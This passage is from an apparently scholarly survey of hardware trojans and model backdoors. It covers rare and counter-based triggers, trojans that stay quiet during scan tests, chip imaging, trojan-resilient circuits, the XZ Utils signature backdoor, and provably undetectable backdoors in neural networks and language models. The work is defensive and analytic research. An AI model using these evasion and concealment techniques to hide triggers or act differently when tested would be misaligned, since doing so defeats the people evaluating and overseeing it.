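A counter makes a trojan much harder to set off. In one benchmark circuit, MERO fired 96% of two-signal triggers, but only 80% when the trojan also had a 32-state counter. For 100,000 random patterns, the figure fell from 94% to 49%. An attacker can use a longer counter, such as a 32-bit one that makes the trojan wait for 4.3 billion occurrences of an event that happens once in a thousand patterns. At a million patterns a second, that takes about 50 days, which is longer than any factory test but well within the years that many chips run.

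Chips usually have a scan chain, test circuitry that lets an engineer load values directly into the memory cells instead of finding a sequence of inputs that produces them. Jayasena and Mishra tested ten AES circuits with trojans behind rare branches, both with and without a scan chain. Their test patterns reached every rare branch within 11 seconds with a scan chain, and between 20% and 100% of the branches after 4 to 17 hours without one.

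But a trojan can behave differently during a test, as Volkswagen's software did. Flottes, Dupuis and colleagues (2015), in *On the Limitations of Logic Testing for Detecting Hardware Trojans Horses*, built six trojans that stayed inactive when the scan chain was in use. Without the scan chain, a commercial tool found a pattern for only one of the six triggers. The researchers then used the scan chain to load an earlier state and let the chip run normally for three clock cycles, so that the trigger condition arose outside test mode. This gave them patterns for five of the six. An attacker could respond by making the trojan wait longer, which would require more gates.

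A trigger can also be built from signals that aren't rare. Thirty-five independent signals that are each active half the time are all active at once in about three of every 10^11 patterns, slightly more rarely than the eight 5% signals above. None of the 35 would appear on a list of rare signals. The output of the gate that combines them would be active very rarely, but that gate belongs to the trojan and isn't in the design the tester simulates. Raising the threshold for rarity brings in more signals and makes the search slower. Testers can add suspicious signals by hand, as Jayasena and Mishra suggest, if they know which ones to suspect.

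Designers can also leave fewer rare signals for an attacker to use. In *Design for Trust Utilizing Rareness Reduction*, Jayasena and Mishra compared six circuits that add 64-bit numbers. One had much rarer signals than the others because it contained long paths of the same kind of gate. Choosing a different adder, or simplifying the logic, makes testing easier without changing what the chip computes.

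Finally, the attacker may know the tests. Foundries often run the production tests, so they have the test patterns and can choose a trigger that no pattern sets off. If a test set misses 1% of 4 × 10^10 possible triggers, the attacker has about 400 million to choose from. A buyer can make this harder by generating new patterns and running them after delivery.

### Looking for unused logic

Some methods can search for a trojan without triggering it. One of them, FANCI, looks for logic that has almost no influence on the rest of the circuit. Its name stands for "Functional Analysis for Nearly-Unused Circuit Identification" (Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods*).

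In a circuit that checks whether a 32-bit number x equals 73519, flipping one bit of x changes the result only if the other 31 bits already match, which is true of one setting in about two billion. FANCI estimates this kind of influence from a sample of input settings and flags wires with very little of it, so it would flag the comparison without ever trying 73519. A related method, VeriTrust, starts with the gates that ordinary verification tests never exercised and checks whether the circuit needs them. Later trojan designs evaded both methods, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

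False alarms are another problem, because circuits without trojans also contain logic that is rarely active. *ADVERSARIAL* (2026) gives the example of circuitry used only for testing the chip. Its method searches the network of gates for unusual structures and doesn't need a clean reference. It takes this approach partly because methods that try to activate rare signals take a lot of computation on large designs.

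Counters need memory cells of their own, which gives inspectors something more specific to look for. Jain and colleagues describe an experiment that found these cells with an infrared laser, which can pass through the silicon from the back of the chip. The researchers made one image with the chip running normally, which showed all the memory cells. They made another while feeding alternating ones and zeros through the scan chain. Memory cells that appeared only in the first image belonged to the trojan. An attacker can't simply add the trojan's cells to the scan chain, because the chip would then fail its factory test.

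### Comparing the chip with its layout

If the designers trust their layout, they can check whether the chip matches it. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023) on four chips from different manufacturing generations, from 90 down to 28 nanometres. The chips consist of standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple operation, with filler cells in the gaps.

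Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the researchers couldn't alter the finished chips, so one group, the red team, made ten changes to each chip's layout instead. The blue team had to find them. Compared with its altered layout, each chip seemed to have four extra logic cells where filler should be and six cells of the wrong type.

The blue team removed silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. Software lined up the images with the layout and compared each cell with others that were supposed to be the same type. Imaging took between 23 and 53 hours per chip, and the comparison took another two to five.

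| Generation | Cells | Extra cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were replaced cells in the smallest generation. It also raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells, which is few enough for a person to check by eye. Dust or debris caused 161 of them.

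This method works equally well however rarely a trojan fires. Its cost depends on the number of cells in the chip, which is in the millions, and not on the number of possible triggers. An attacker who makes a trigger rarer by adding more signals also has to add more gates, which gives the inspector more to find. (Comparing a suspect language model's weights with the original's has the same advantage.)

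### What the image can't show

The three misses could have come from poor images or from cells that really look alike. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the images to find out which. Their method compares the positions of vias, vertical connections that show up as bright dots. It found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the blue team had missed. It gave fewer false alarms on the 90 nm and 28 nm chips. On the 65 nm chip, however, it gave more than 5,000, because bright specks looked like vias.

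But better image analysis can't distinguish cells whose vias are in identical places. The 28 nm chip's standard cell library had five such pairs with different functions. The cells in most of these pairs do opposite things. For example, a buffer passes its input on unchanged and an inverter flips it, so swapping one for the other reverses a signal without visibly changing the chip.

Dorschel and colleagues showed that two such swaps in a small 28 nm processor could disable the check on whether a program may perform a privileged operation, though they didn't manufacture the chip. This trojan has no trigger, so an ordinary test that tried a forbidden operation would expose it. A version with a trigger would need many more swaps.

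The researchers' remedy was to tell the design software not to use the nine cell types in the five pairs. This increased the processor's area, delay and power consumption by less than 0.05% each. An attacker could still insert those cells, but each would look different from the cell it replaced.

An attacker who controls the foundry can also change the doping, the impurities that determine how a transistor conducts. This can alter a circuit's behaviour without changing the shapes visible in an ordinary image of the chip. Special microscopy can reveal some of these changes, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that examining a whole chip this way would be extremely costly.

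Imaging also destroys the chip, so a buyer has to judge the rest from a sample. If the attacker altered all of them, imaging one is enough. But if only 1% contain the trojan, the buyer has to image 299 randomly chosen chips for a 95% chance of including an altered one. At the average imaging time in the 2023 study, that would take one microscope about 15 months. The formula from the beginning, (1 − ε)^m, applies here too, but ε is now the share of altered chips and doesn't depend on the trigger. Altering only some chips would normally require a second set of the expensive masks that print the circuit.

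Comparing a chip with its layout can't reveal a trojan that was already in the design. Both imaging studies assume that the design had none. But a supplier, a dishonest employee or compromised design software could have put one there, and the chip would still match its layout because both would contain the trojan. Intel had a similar problem when a circuit and its specification shared a mistake. To guard against a trojan in the design, the buyer would have to examine the design itself, or build the product so that a trojan in one part can't do much harm.

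## Trojan-resilient circuits: making an unfound trigger useless

A buyer who can't find a trojan can still try to keep its trigger from reaching the chip. *Private Circuits III* (Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert, 2016) describes a way to do this by making ordinary use resemble a test, whereas emissions testers caught Volkswagen by making their tests more like ordinary driving. If a chip receives the same kind of input in testing and in use, a trojan that stays inactive during a long test will probably stay inactive during a short period of use.

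In 2011, Waksman and Sethumadhavan proposed in *Silencing Hardware Backdoors* that small trusted units encrypt the data entering an untrusted part of a chip and shuffle the order of events, so that a trigger no longer arrives in the form the attacker planned. Dziembowski and colleagues later turned such ideas into a method for any circuit, with a numerical guarantee, which they call testing amplification.

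### A trojan that counts

An attacker who knows that the buyer always runs 400,000 tests can plant a trojan that fires at the chip's 500,000th calculation, and the chip will pass every test. The buyer therefore draws the number of tests at random, with every number from one to a million equally likely, and keeps it secret. After the tests, the buyer uses the chip 1,000 times and retires it.

The trojan first fires in use only if the buyer ran between 499,000 and 499,999 tests. It fires during testing if the buyer ran more, and the buyer throws the chip away; if the buyer ran fewer, the chip is retired before its 500,000th calculation. The chance of a failure in use is therefore 1,000 in a million, or one in 1,000. The attacker can't improve on this by choosing another trigger count, because at most 1,000 of the possible numbers of tests lead to a failure in use for any trigger count. For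 n uses and at most t tests, the chance is at most n/t.

### Splitting the input

Testing a chip on random numbers doesn't stop a trojan that waits for a special input, such as 73519, because the attacker can send that input after testing ends. The buyer therefore has to keep the real input from reaching the chip.

A small trusted circuit, the master, splits each input into three random pieces and gives them to three separate chips. It could split 73519 into 18204, 90377 and 64938. These add up to 173519, and keeping only the last five digits gives 73519. The master picks two of the pieces at random and chooses the third to make the total right. Any one piece is then equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99,999, whatever the input was.

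To add two split numbers, each chip adds its own pieces. To multiply them, the chips must also exchange intermediate results, which they first disguise with fresh random numbers. Cryptographers call this secure multiparty computation. The master then combines the chips' results into the answer. Bronchain, Dassy and colleagues built a version in which each chip holds two random-looking numbers instead of one, but the principle is the same (*Implementing Trojan-Resilient Hardware from (Mostly) Untrusted Components Designed by Colluding Manufacturers*, 2018).

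An attacker can still build a chip that miscalculates when one of the pieces it receives is 73519. But that value now appears equally often in testing and in use, and nobody can send it on purpose. In the notation of Srivastava's bounds, the scheme makes δ equal to ε. The timing of the chip's first wrong calculation no longer depends on when testing ended, so the n/t limit also applies to this trojan and to trojans that combine counts with values.

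Unlike a failure rate from ordinary testing, the guarantee holds even if the attacker chooses every input during use.

### Extra copies

A risk of one in 1,000 is too high for many uses. The buyer can lower it by building several groups of three chips and having the master take a majority vote on their answers. Each group gets its own random pieces and its own secret number of tests.

All the chips can come from the same dishonest manufacturer. Even if every chip contains the same trojan, set to activate at the 500,000th calculation, the groups reach that calculation at different times. Unlike the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, the groups fail independently because of the buyer's random numbers, regardless of how the chips were built.

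If each group fails in use with probability 1/1,000, at least two of three groups fail with probability of about three in a million. With five groups, the chance that at least three fail is about one in 100 million. For λ groups, Bronchain and colleagues give the general bound

(4n/t)^⌈λ/2⌉,

where ⌈λ/2⌉ is half the number of groups, rounded up. The attacker wins only if at least that many groups fail. For any particular set of that many groups, the chance that all of them fail is at most (n/t)^⌈λ/2⌉. The λ groups form 2^λ possible sets, which accounts for the factor of 4.

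### What the buyer has to trust, and what it costs

The master has to be free of Trojans. Gałązka (2024) explains in *Provable countermeasures against Hardware Trojans* that no scheme can protect a device if the attacker can freely replace every part of it. Bronchain and colleagues kept the master to a few hundred gates, while one of the smallest published circuits for the AES encryption standard needs about 2,400. An inspector can examine a few hundred gates much more closely than the million or more cells of a whole chip.

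The three chips in a group may communicate only through the master, since they could otherwise put the pieces back together. Bronchain and colleagues gave each chip on their board its own power supply and disconnected the shared programming cable after setup. The buyer also needs a trusted way to check the test results. The scheme covers only triggers that arrive through the chip's normal inputs, so a trojan could still be triggered by a radio receiver, a temperature sensor or its own clock.

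The prototype had one master and one group of three chips, cost $120, and encrypted about 2.4 megabits a second with AES. Bronchain and colleagues estimate that a system with 13 groups and faster connections would cost $640. After a week of testing, that system could encrypt one gigabit with about a 2^-89 chance of a wrong output, or one in 6 × 10^26. At the projected speed of roughly 30 megabits a second, encrypting that gigabit would take about half a minute. The design could therefore suit a device that handles a few very sensitive messages, but not a general-purpose processor.

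### Later designs

Other designs remove the limit on the number of calculations but have other drawbacks. In one, the untrusted chip produces a short mathematical proof with every answer, and the master releases the answer only if the proof is correct. This design needs a more complicated master, and a trojan can shut the system down by producing bad proofs.

*Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography* (Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2021) proposed a much simpler scheme. It uses 12 ordinary copies of the chip, and the master sends each input to some of them and checks that their answers agree. The inputs must be random and independent, and the chip must not need to remember earlier calculations. Under these conditions, the scheme will probably expose the trojans if they corrupt more than about 1/T of the outputs, where T is the maximum number of tests per copy.

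No scheme of this simple kind can do much better. Suppose all 12 copies give the same wrong answer on a secret set containing one input in 100 million. If the buyer tests each copy on a million random inputs, there is about an 89% chance that all 12 million tests miss the set. Comparing the copies doesn't help, because they agree on the wrong answer. An attacker who could choose the inputs would then trigger the payload every time, so the 2016 scheme splits the inputs to prevent this.

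Gałązka also describes *efficiently testable circuits*, which she and others developed in 2023. This approach assumes that the attacker can tamper with the circuit but has to keep its arrangement of gates and wires. The designer converts the circuit into a version less than 20 times as large, which can be checked with a small fixed set of tests. A circuit that passes can then run without limit. The impossibility argument doesn't apply because the assumption limits what the chip could be, just as knowing a polynomial's degree limits what the polynomial could be. The buyer would need other evidence that the arrangement is unchanged, such as images of the chip.

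### Programs that correct themselves

Around 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found a related way to use a faulty program safely. For some functions, a program that is right on most inputs can be used to get the right answer on every input with high probability (summarised in Warmbrand, 2003, *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*).

Suppose a program P should multiply a number by 3 and keep the last five digits, but it returns 0 on the trigger input 73519, where the right answer is 20557. To compute the answer for 73519, the user adds a random number, say 41200, and drops the extra digit to get 14719. The user then runs P on 14719 and 41200 instead of 73519, and P returns 44157 and 23600. The difference is 20557, the right answer.

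This works because the function is linear, so f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x) for any r. If r is random, x + r is also random, even though x is not. If P is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, each of the two calls has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, so the difference is wrong at most 2% of the time. The user repeats this 11 times with new random numbers and takes the majority answer. That answer can be wrong only if at least six attempts are wrong, which happens less than once in 30 million times.

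The user still has to know that P is wrong on at most 1% of inputs. By the rule of three, 300 random tests without an error support this with 95% confidence. After about 1,400 such tests, the chance of accepting a program with a higher error rate is only one in a million. The structure of the function turns this limit on the overall error rate into a guarantee for every input, including the one the attacker chose.

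The user doesn't need a second program to check the answers. Self-testing checks whether P(x + y) equals P(x) + P(y) for random x and y. If this almost always holds, P agrees with some linear function on most inputs. Checking that P(x + 1) − P(x) is usually 3 then shows that this linear function is the right one.

However, P has to behave the same way each time. A program that counts its calls could pass the tests and then fail on every input, and keeping the number of tests secret addresses this problem. The function also needs a rule linking its value at one input to its values at random others. Polynomials of degree d have such a rule too. The user can choose a random line through x, query P at d + 1 other points on it and calculate the value at x. Most programs have no such rule, but the 2016 chip scheme works for any circuit because the designer rebuilds the circuit to calculate with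 random pieces.

### Adding noise to a neural network's input

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. They then ask whether the model's user can neutralise a backdoor without detecting it.

In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company can sell customers a small change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, that guarantees approval. The bank could respond with smoothing, which adds random noise to every application before the model processes it. If the trigger is an exact pattern in the last two digits, randomly changing the amount by a few hundred dollars will usually destroy it while barely affecting decisions on honest applications.

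The bank has to know how large a change the trigger makes. A company that knows how much noise the bank adds can plant a trigger that requires a larger change. The bank can then add more noise, but at some point the model becomes useless for honest customers as well. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implemented one of these backdoors for a simple type of model but left smoothing for later experiments.

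Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out another weakness. A trainer who wants the model to mistreat one person can corrupt its answers for every input close to that person's data. Adding noise then only moves the input from one corrupted point to another. The corrupted region can be so small that the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

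The method in the 2024 paper therefore queries the model at points far from the input in question, as Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld did. The paper compares this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone finding them.

Suppose the true answers are close to a linear function of several measurements. The trick with x + r no longer works, because measurements have limited ranges. If every age in the data is between 0 and 100, adding a random age to 90 will usually give an age above 100, which the model has never had to handle. Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick two random points on a straight line with x, so that each point on its own looks like an ordinary input. They then draw a line through the model's answers at those two points and use it to estimate the answer at x. If the model returns 10 at position 2 and 16 at position 5, and x is at position 8, the estimate is 22. They repeat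 this with new points and take the median, so a few corrupted answers have little effect.

The method needs no training data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of measurements. But extending a line magnifies small errors. With 100 measurements, the basic guarantee requires the model's answers on most inputs to be 2,000 times as accurate as the final answer. A refined version reduces this loss of accuracy if the noise in the true data is harmless. For polynomials of degree d in n measurements, errors grow by a factor of roughly (nd²)^d, which is about 160,000 for a quadratic function of 100 measurements.

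Another method in the paper covers functions of yes/no inputs, such as shallow decision trees, that depend mainly on a few strong patterns. The defender queries the suspect model to find out which patterns matter, then measures their strengths on trusted data instead of using the model's own values. If the model is accurate, the queries will reveal the strong patterns. This produces a whole clean model, whereas the line method cleans only one answer at a time.

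These guarantees depend on what the true answers look like, not on how the attacker built the model. The defender can check the suspect model's average accuracy with a few samples, but usually has to make the strong assumption that the true answers have the right structure. Someone who knows that the answers are nearly linear can often train a new model efficiently, although the paper gives cases where cleaning is more efficient than learning. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

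### Why prompts are hard to split

In principle, several chips could run a language model on random pieces of a prompt, just as they could run any other circuit. This would protect the user from a trojan in the chips but not from a backdoor in the model's weights. The scheme ensures that the chips compute the specified function, which here includes the backdoor, so their combined computation would still act on the whole trigger and return the payload.

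Self-correction would need a rule for calculating the answer to one prompt from answers to random, unrelated prompts. Arithmetic has such rules, but nobody knows one for questions in English. A user can divide some tasks, such as summarising a long document, among several models, but the model given the passage with the trigger still receives the trigger intact.

Smoothing is easier to imitate. Suppose a program randomly deletes a fifth of a prompt's tokens before the model reads it. A four-token trigger survives with probability 0.8^4, or about 41%, so most of several randomised copies of the prompt would not contain it. But an attacker who expects this can repeat the trigger ten times, and at least one repetition survives 99.5% of the time. The deletions can also remove the word "not", a digit from a sum or a bracket from a piece of code. If the answers are long texts, the program can't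 simply count votes, because two good answers rarely use the same words.

Rewording a prompt keeps more of its meaning and would often break up an arbitrary trigger phrase. It wouldn't remove a trigger that depends on the meaning, such as the fishing trip that set off misaligned answers in GPT-4o, because taking out the mention of fishing would change the question.

*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) lists other ways to neutralise backdoors while a language model is in use. One method adds "defensive demonstrations", or examples of good answers, to the prompt, but the trigger still reaches the model, so this can't offer the kind of guarantee that random pieces give a chip. *BackFlush* (2026) aims to detect and eliminate backdoors without prior knowledge of them.

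In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) tries to learn the trigger rule itself. The proof applies to backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels of poisoned training examples. Such training has to teach the model which inputs are triggers, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat it and learn the same rule. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

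Blocking every input that matches the rule would make the trigger useless even if the attacker kept inventing new versions of it. But the defender needs examples of the trigger to learn from, and Kaneko expects them to come from red-teaming or from investigations after an attack. A defender facing a secret trigger that nobody has used may have no examples.

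## Triggers locked with a secret key: the XZ Utils backdoor and undetectable backdoors in neural networks

Anyone who can read the code can learn Volkswagen's trigger, or the one in the line "if x = 73519". An attacker can prevent this with cryptography. The code then contains a check for the trigger, but reading the check doesn't help anyone produce an input that passes it.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

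In early 2024, two releases of XZ Utils contained a backdoor with such a check. XZ Utils is a set of data compression tools used on Linux machines, from servers to embedded controllers. On Debian and several other versions of Linux, OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely, loads some of XZ Utils' code. The trigger was a login message with the attacker's digital signature, and the backdoor then ran whatever command the message contained.

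In a digital signature scheme, the owner signs messages with a private key. Anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key but can't use it to sign. The backdoor contained only the public key, so, as *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) explains, only attackers with the private key could use it. The signature scheme was Ed448, whose designers aimed to make forging a signature take about 2^224 steps. By comparison, the 10^20 possible four-token triggers from the first section are only about 2^66.

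If the signature was wrong, the login continued as usual. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda concluded that nobody could write a reliable network scanner for the backdoor (reposted in Patrakov, 2024). The signature also covered a key that identified the target server, so a message recorded on one server would not have worked on another.

Andres Freund, a software developer, found the backdoor without triggering it, as he describes in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). Over several weeks he had noticed that logins on a development version of Debian used a lot of processor time, and that Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, reported odd errors. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund recorded the processor's path through the program with the backdoor active and inactive, then examined the code where the two recordings diverged.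 He published his findings on 29 March 2024, before most Linux distributions had adopted the affected releases.

A tester who checked only whether logins succeeded or failed would have seen nothing wrong. But a program's running time is also an output, and the backdoor changed it on ordinary logins. Srivastava's theorems in the first section assume that a system with a trigger behaves exactly like a clean one until the trigger arrives, which was not true here. Freund then gave up black-box testing and examined the program's internals.

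No one can rely on this method. "Looks like this got caught by chance," Valsorda wrote. The second affected release already contained changes to work around the Valgrind errors, and a more careful attacker might also have removed the delay.

Defenders can search more systematically when they have a clean version to compare against. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which language models summarised the differences between a compromised build of XZ Utils and an earlier one, then judged whether the changes were malicious. GPT-5 flagged the compromised build, whether it worked from its own summaries or from those of the smaller GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini, working from its own summaries, judged the changes harmless. The attack had been public for over a year by then, so the models may have recognised it from their training data.

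### Two kinds of undetectability

A neural network might contain a backdoor without any such side effects. In a 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues precisely defined what it means for a backdoor to be undetectable.

The definition starts with an honest training procedure, which the attacker replaces with one that produces both a network and a secret backdoor key. With the key, the attacker can slightly change any input so that the network gives a different answer. The trigger therefore depends on the input and is not one fixed phrase or number. In the loan example from the previous section, the company can calculate a small change for each customer's application.

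The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient observer can tell the attacker's networks from honest ones noticeably better than by guessing. An efficient observer is one whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, such as its square or cube. The definition comes in two versions:

- With black-box undetectability, the observer can choose inputs and see the outputs.
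- With white-box undetectability, the observer also has the complete description of the network, including all its weights.

The argument in the first section limited the number of tests, but these definitions limit the observer's computing power and let the observer run as many tests as that power allows.

Both versions compare the suspect network with what honest training would have produced. Neither requires the honestly trained network to be safe, which matters for the white-box results.

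### A backdoor for any model

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can give any classifier a black-box undetectable backdoor, as long as secure digital signatures exist. The backdoored model contains the original classifier and a signature check, which treats part of each input as a message and another part, such as the least significant digits, as a possible signature. The check sets the output if the signature is valid, and otherwise the original classifier does.

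The two models can differ only on an input that contains a valid signature, so a tester who finds such an input without the private key has forged a signature. Finding a trigger without the key is therefore infeasible if forging a signature is infeasible.

This remains true even if the tester can also query the original model and compare its answers with the suspect's, or read the suspect model's code. Like the analysts of XZ Utils, a tester who read the code would see the public key but still be unable to sign anything. Observing the attacker at work doesn't help either, because signatures on old messages don't reveal how to sign a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

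But a tester who reads the code can see the check, because the construction does not hide it. The backdoor is undetectable only to someone who can run the model but not inspect it. Someone who has the original model could find the added part by comparing the two, without producing a trigger. Once an inspector has found the check, the operator can run it on incoming inputs and block any that pass.

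Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can also keep further training from removing the backdoor. They convert any neural network into one of similar size that computes the same function but doesn't change under gradient descent, the usual training method. However, the network would look suspicious because it couldn't learn anything new.

### Srivastava's trapdoor

A patternless trigger can be rare in testing and common in use only if someone knows more than the evaluator, as the first section explained. Srivastava proves that cryptography can create this difference in knowledge.

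The proof uses a trapdoor one-way function f, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret called the trapdoor. Each input to the model has two parts, x and p, and contains the trigger if f(p) = x. An evaluator who picks both parts at random almost never produces the trigger. If x has 2,048 bits, a common key size in RSA encryption, the trigger probability ε is less than one in 10^616. In use, someone with the trapdoor calculates a matching p for every x, so the trigger is present every time and δ is 1.

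No efficient evaluator can distinguish the two models by their outputs. If one model is always harmless in use and the other always harmful, the evaluator can do little better than guess which one it is testing. By the reasoning behind Srivastava's first bound, the expected error in its risk estimate is then about 0.25 or more, whichever tests it chooses.

This depends on the evaluator being unable to compute f. Otherwise, the evaluator could pick any p, calculate x = f(p), and have a trigger without reversing f. So f must be secret, although public-key encryption normally publishes the function. An inspector who extracted f from the model's weights could set off the payload. The signature backdoor is stronger here because its check can be public.

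### Hiding from someone who can read the weights

White-box undetectability is much harder to achieve, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for certain networks with one hidden layer. In the main case, each hidden neuron adds up the input values with random weights and takes the cosine of the result. Training leaves these weights fixed and adjusts only how the network combines the neurons' outputs into a yes-or-no answer.

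The attacker runs the correct training algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The tampered numbers still look random but contain a faint repeating pattern along one secret direction. Moving an input a short way in that direction shifts every wave by about half a period, which reverses the wave's sign and therefore the network's answer.

Anyone who could efficiently tell these weights from weights without a backdoor could also efficiently solve a hard problem about lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and the problem is to find a very short step from one point to another. This is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows an efficient method for hundreds of dimensions. A second construction, for networks with a different type of neuron, relies on the difficulty of finding a clique hidden in a large random graph.

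A clean reference doesn't help here, because two honest training runs with different random numbers also produce different weights. Even with proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm on the right data, the client would still have to supply the random numbers or verify how the trainer chose them to rule out a backdoor.

The theorem also limits tools for proving neural networks safe. Suppose honest training always produced networks whose outputs stay the same when their inputs change slightly, and a fast tool could always prove this. The tool would succeed on every honest network and fail on every backdoored one, so it would detect the backdoor. If the theorem's assumption is correct, no such tool can exist for these networks.

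However, the cosine backdoor gives its owner little real power. Unlike a signature, the change is the same for every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can copy it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a more basic weakness, which it credits to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn: someone without the key can efficiently find changes that fool the network even more effectively than the backdoor does. An honest network, which an inspector can't distinguish from the backdoored one, is already easy to fool.

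### When unlimited computing power hardly helps

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of undetectability, for networks with many layers. An observer who has all the weights and unlimited computing power can still do only slightly better than guessing. The theorem has three conditions:

- The first layer is a table of random numbers that training leaves unchanged. It turns n input values into m values, where m is much smaller than n.
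- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences by too much, so inputs that are far apart after the first layer stay reasonably far apart.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values of an image.

The backdoor is a secret list of n numbers, each +1 or −1. When its owner adds the list to any input, the network's output hardly changes. For example, suppose a first layer has three inputs with weights 0.9, −0.4 and 0.5, and one output. The input (10, 20, 30) gives 9 − 8 + 15 = 16. Adding the list (+1, +1, −1) changes the input to (11, 21, 29), which gives 9.9 − 8.4 + 14.5 = 16.

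With three weights, anyone can find this list by trying all eight. With 100 weights, there are about 10^30 lists. Some nearly cancel out by chance, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one as good as the attacker's. The attacker avoids the search by choosing the list first and then drawing random weights that suit it.

This also explains why unlimited computing power helps so little. An honest network almost certainly has lists that work just as well, so finding one doesn't prove that a network has a backdoor. The main difference is that the attacker knows such a list for the backdoored network, while nobody knows one for the honest network. A tester who rejected every network with such inputs would reject nearly every honest network too.

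Bogdanov and colleagues measure the remaining difference as a total variation distance, D. If an observer sees one network that is equally likely to be honest or backdoored, their best guess is right with probability ½ + D/2. The theorem shows that D is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. Suppose the first layer reduces a greyscale image of one million pixels (n) to 100 values (m). Then √(m/n) is 0.01, and the observer guesses right at most about 50.5% of the time.

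An observer can get roughly this small advantage by adding up the squares of all the weights in the first layer. The example has 100 million weights, and the expected total for a network without the backdoor is 100 million. The backdoor lowers the expected total by about 100, but the total normally varies by about 14,000 from one network to the next.

The backdoor only lets its owner make two clearly different inputs look almost the same to the network. This could cause a false match in a system that compares images, but the attacker can't use it to run arbitrary commands, as they could with the XZ backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a harmless use. Only the trainer knows the list, so showing it could prove who trained the network.

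The demonstration used small pictures of clothing, with n = 784 and m = 256. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier using those numbers was right about 89% of the time. The theorem guarantees very little for a network of this size, because √(m/n) is 0.57. An observer using only the sum of squares would guess right about 58% of the time.

Bogdanov and colleagues also compared their planted lists with the best ones three search methods found, for first layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The planted lists brought the outputs hundreds of millions of times closer together than those did. They are also far better than any list an honest layer of that size would contain by chance, so an observer with unlimited computing power could tell a layer with a planted list from an honest one. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient observer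 could, but leave the question open.

### What obfuscation adds

The signature backdoor works in any model, but inspecting the model can reveal it. An attacker could try to hide it with program obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how it works.

The best-studied form, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that if two programs of the same size compute exactly the same function, no efficient observer can tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. A clean model and a backdoored one compute different functions, because their outputs differ on the triggers. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore conclude that this guarantee alone is too weak for white-box undetectability. In practice, an obfuscated model would also stand out among ordinary ones.

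In 2024, Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues used obfuscation to construct white-box undetectable backdoors for a class of neural networks and for language models. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the models without backdoors must also contain obfuscated circuits in this construction, and that the method is far too inefficient for practical use. In 2026, other researchers extended undetectable backdoors to pretrained image classifiers, offering either guarantees against efficient observers or experimental evidence.

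### Ordinary language models

Goldwasser and colleagues write that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Their theorems prove this for the backdoors constructed in the paper, but not for every backdoor in every model.

The black-box theorem applies most widely. A company that offers a language model over the internet could run a signature check alongside it in ordinary software. Customers see only the outputs, so no feasible amount of testing could rule this out.

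If the company publishes the weights, the signature check has to be inside them. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a network four layers deep can check certain signatures, so a large language model would have ample room for one of these checks. An inspector might have trouble finding it among billions of weights, but nobody has proved that this must be hard.

The white-box theorems for random first layers don't cover ordinary language models. Language models read tokens, so their inputs are discrete, but training adjusts their first layer, a table of numbers, along with the layers after it. Many different prompts also lead to the same next token, which breaks the condition that distinct inputs stay apart. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether an undetectable backdoor in a network's initial random weights could survive normal training.

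All these constructions require the attacker to control the model's code, its weights or the random numbers used in training. An attacker who can only add documents to the training data would have to teach the model to check signatures from examples. Kaneko's result in the previous section suggests that this is much less secure, because a defender with enough examples could learn the same rule. The 250 poisoned documents in the first section planted a much simpler trigger, and nobody designed the fishing-trip trigger. The theorems give no reason to think that either trigger is impossible to find.

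### The assumptions after autumn 2026

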